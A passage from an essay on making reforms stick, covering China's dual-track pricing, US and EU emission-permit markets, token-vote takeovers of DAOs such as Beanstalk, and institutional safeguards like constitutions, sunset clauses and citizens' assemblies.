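| Coal, 1981 to 1989 (million tonnes) | 329 to 427 | 293 to 628 |
| Jobs, 1978 to 1994 (millions) | 74.5 to 83.6 | 49 to 233 |

Lau, Qian and Roland point out in *Pareto-Improving Economic Reforms through Dual-Track Liberalization* that the state has to keep enforcing the old plan. China's state did so, but Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1992 that partial reform failed in the Soviet Union because suppliers could divert materials from state factories to private buyers who paid more.

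The reform also gave officials a stake in growth. Private firms were insecure, and the state attacked them in several political campaigns during the 1980s. Most new firms therefore belonged to townships, villages and other local governments, and by 1993 these firms produced 42 per cent of industrial output. Qian argues that the national government had reason to leave township and village firms alone, because their profits paid for roads, irrigation and other local services. The national government also let people hold bank accounts anonymously, which made it harder for officials to seize savings later.

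Qian's claim that nobody lost is open to dispute. Bramall, in *Chinese Transition Paths*, objects that people with access to state goods bought them cheaply and resold them at market prices, and traces much of China's present wealth inequality to this. In the coal example, an official who diverted the power station's 100 tonnes could make 1,000. Such people have reason to oppose further reform. Hellman, in *Winners Take All*, found that in post-communist countries the early winners from partial reform did more to obstruct further reform than the losers did.

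### Free permits for polluters

In 1990 the United States used a similar method to reduce sulphur dioxide from power stations. It set a national limit and gave existing plants tradable permits, each allowing one ton of emissions a year. Suppose plant A can cut a ton for $100, plant B can cut one for $500, and a permit costs $300. A cuts its emissions whichever plant receives the permit, because A would sell it to B and B would keep it. Congress could therefore hand out permits to win votes without changing which plants cut their emissions. The Senate passed the bill by 89 to 11.

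To win this support, the government gave up the money it could have raised by auctioning the permits. At the 2004 price of $273, a year's 8.95 million permits were worth about $2.4 billion, which the government could have used to cut other taxes. Schmalensee and Stavins explain in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2012) that regulators based electricity prices on costs, so Congress expected customers to benefit from the free permits.

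Power stations' emissions fell by 36 per cent between 1990 and 2004, even though they generated 25 per cent more electricity from coal. Cheaper rail freight accounted for roughly a third of the early reduction because it made low-sulphur coal from the western states more attractive. The estimated benefits are $59 billion to $116 billion a year, nearly all from better health, and the estimated costs are no more than $2 billion.

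The market collapsed anyway. Doctors had learned that the pollution was more harmful than Congress had thought, but the law gave the environmental agency no power to lower the limit. The agency tried to lower it under another part of the law, but a court struck down the plan in July 2008. The price of a permit fell from $315 to $115 in a day. New rules then restricted trade between states, and by 2012 a permit sold for 56 cents. Emissions stayed low, but the permits that companies had saved by cutting early were almost worthless.

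Europe's carbon market, which opened in 2005, also gave most permits away. Many power companies could set their own prices. A company that burned coal used up permits it could have sold, so it added their value to its customers' bills and kept the money. Governments had also issued too many permits, and the permit price fell almost to zero in 2007. But the European Union was able to change its rules. Since 2013 most power companies have had to buy their permits, and the EU later began withdrawing surplus ones. The permit price briefly passed €100 in 2023, and by 2024 emissions from the power stations and factories covered were about half their 2005 level, though subsidies for wind and solar power also contributed.

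Free permits don't guarantee support, either. In 2009 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill to create a carbon market that would have given away most permits at first, but the Senate abandoned its own version.

### Code that its voters can rewrite

People who lose under a new system keep fighting it after it is adopted. Tullock's argument about monopolies implies that a firm may spend almost as much on lobbyists as it would gain from abolishing a rule. Closing the loopholes in a rule can make lobbying more attractive, because the firm can then gain only by changing the rule.

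A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, keeps its money and its rules in computer code on a blockchain. People who hold its tokens vote on proposals, usually with one vote per token. The code counts the votes and carries out the result, so no clerk can miscount them or refuse to pay. Anyone can see who voted for what, whereas lobbying is hard to observe. *Concave is the New Linear* puts the money that DAOs control at more than $8 billion.

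Many token holders delegate their votes. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) studied 54 DAOs in *Systematizing DAO Governance* and had figures on delegates for 52. In the typical one, the largest delegate had about 42 per cent of the delegated votes and the ten largest had about 98 per cent. Votes cast on recent proposals averaged 4.3 per cent of all tokens. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where delegates had enough votes to reach the quorum, the minimum vote for a valid decision, the largest delegate could reach it alone. This doesn't mean that large delegates abuse their position or can pass proposals alone. Pahari (2026) argues in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* that delegation and other features meant to improve security or participation help cause this concentration of power.

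Low turnout makes a takeover cheap. Suppose a DAO has a million tokens worth $10 each and a treasury of $5 million, and holders usually vote only 43,000 of those tokens. An attacker who buys slightly more than 43,000 tokens, for about $430,000, can outvote them and transfer the treasury to herself, provided she meets the quorum and nobody notices in time to stop her.

She may be able to borrow them instead of buying them. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, describes how Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency, lost about $182 million in April 2022. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion through a "flash loan", which the borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. That was enough for a two-thirds majority, and the attacker made about $76 million. *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022) reports that Beanstalk offered a bounty for the return of 90 per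 cent of the money. When Beanstalk reopened that August, a small group of key-holders had to carry out votes, which had previously taken effect automatically.

In August 2026 an attacker took about $8.5 million from the lending platform Term Finance. The tokens that controlled its funds cost the attacker about $951, according to Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M* (2026). The code worked as written. The company then stopped new deposits and revoked the powers that token votes had controlled.

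The best-documented defence is a trusted party who can block proposals. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) examined ten attacks in which someone acquired tokens to force through a proposal. Five failed, and in each of those a trusted party could veto proposals or refuse to certify them. One of the successful attacks was also on a DAO with a veto-holder, who didn't use the veto.

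Many DAOs also impose a delay between a vote and its effect, which helps only if someone is watching. Faridi (2026), in *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*, reports that the crypto exchange Binance said it had helped stop a suspicious proposal aimed at another organization's $1.2 million treasury with less than 48 hours to spare. Delays can also hold up corrections. In 2021, token holders in Compound, another lending platform, approved a faulty update that paid out tokens by mistake, and the fix had to go through the same slow procedure.

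A quorum protects a DAO only as long as the people in charge don't change it. In October 2026, Abracadabra's members voted to shut it down on the second attempt, after it had cut the quorum from 3 billion tokens to 300 million, worth about $26,000. Harrison (2026), in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol*, calls the proposal controversial. But a fixed quorum can also leave an organization unable to make decisions when its members stop participating. In 11 of the DAOs that Madhwal and colleagues studied, the quorum was higher than the total number of delegated votes.

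### Protecting rules without freezing them

A constitution is the usual way to protect a promise from the next majority. If the workers' payment of 40 were in a constitution that required a two-thirds vote to amend, landowners with 35 per cent of the seats could defend it. They would still rely on judges to rule against the government and on officials to obey the judges. The protection also depends on the wording. Alaska's constitution protects the Permanent Fund but not the dividend formula, so a governor could halve the dividend. A constitution also makes bad rules harder to remove. Djankov and colleagues found that reforms involving new technology succeed more often than legal or administrative ones, which fits the idea that reforms fail when many people can veto them.

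Expiry dates do the opposite, because supporters of a law that lapses after ten years have to get it passed again. This protects the public from a rule that has outlived its purpose or that an industry has captured, but only if legislators review the law honestly. For decades, the US Congress kept renewing many temporary tax breaks, and each renewal gave legislators another chance to seek donations from the firms that depended on them. Short-lived rules also discourage investment, since firms are reluctant to build a cleaner power station to earn permits that may soon be worthless.

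Politicians have a conflict of interest when they write election rules. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia gave the job to 160 citizens, chosen largely by lot, who had no seats to lose. They met for most of a year and proposed a new voting system. In the 2005 referendum 57.7 per cent voted for it, but the government had required 60 per cent, so the old system stayed. A lottery makes it hard to bribe members before they are selected, but because they serve only once, they have no pension or career to lose if they take a bribe afterwards. They also depend on staff to choose their expert witnesses and on politicians to act on the result.

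Small trials limit the damage from a bad design and can win over doubters. When Mexico began paying poor families to keep their children in school in 1997, it randomly chose which of 506 villages would start first, so that researchers could compare them with those that started later. The good results helped the scheme survive a change of ruling party in 2000, though a later president ended it in 2019. Trials rely on independent evaluators and a government willing to publish bad results. They also reveal little about manipulation, because few people will spend money on getting around a rule that may be gone in a year. Colombia's poverty score looked sound at first, and officials took several years to corrupt it on a large scale.

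Competition between jurisdictions gives people another defence, because they can leave a place with bad rules. It gives less protection to those who can't easily move, so a city may cut taxes for a company that might leave and raise them on homeowners. It also relies on a central government to keep internal borders open and to let local governments bear the consequences of their mistakes. In the 1980s China let many provinces keep a large part of any extra tax they raised, and Qian credits this with turning local officials into "helping hands" for business. But the central government could rewrite those contracts, and in 1994 it took a larger share. To win the provinces over, it guaranteed each at least its 1993 revenue. The provinces then collected unusually large amounts of tax in the last months of 1993 to raise the guarantee.
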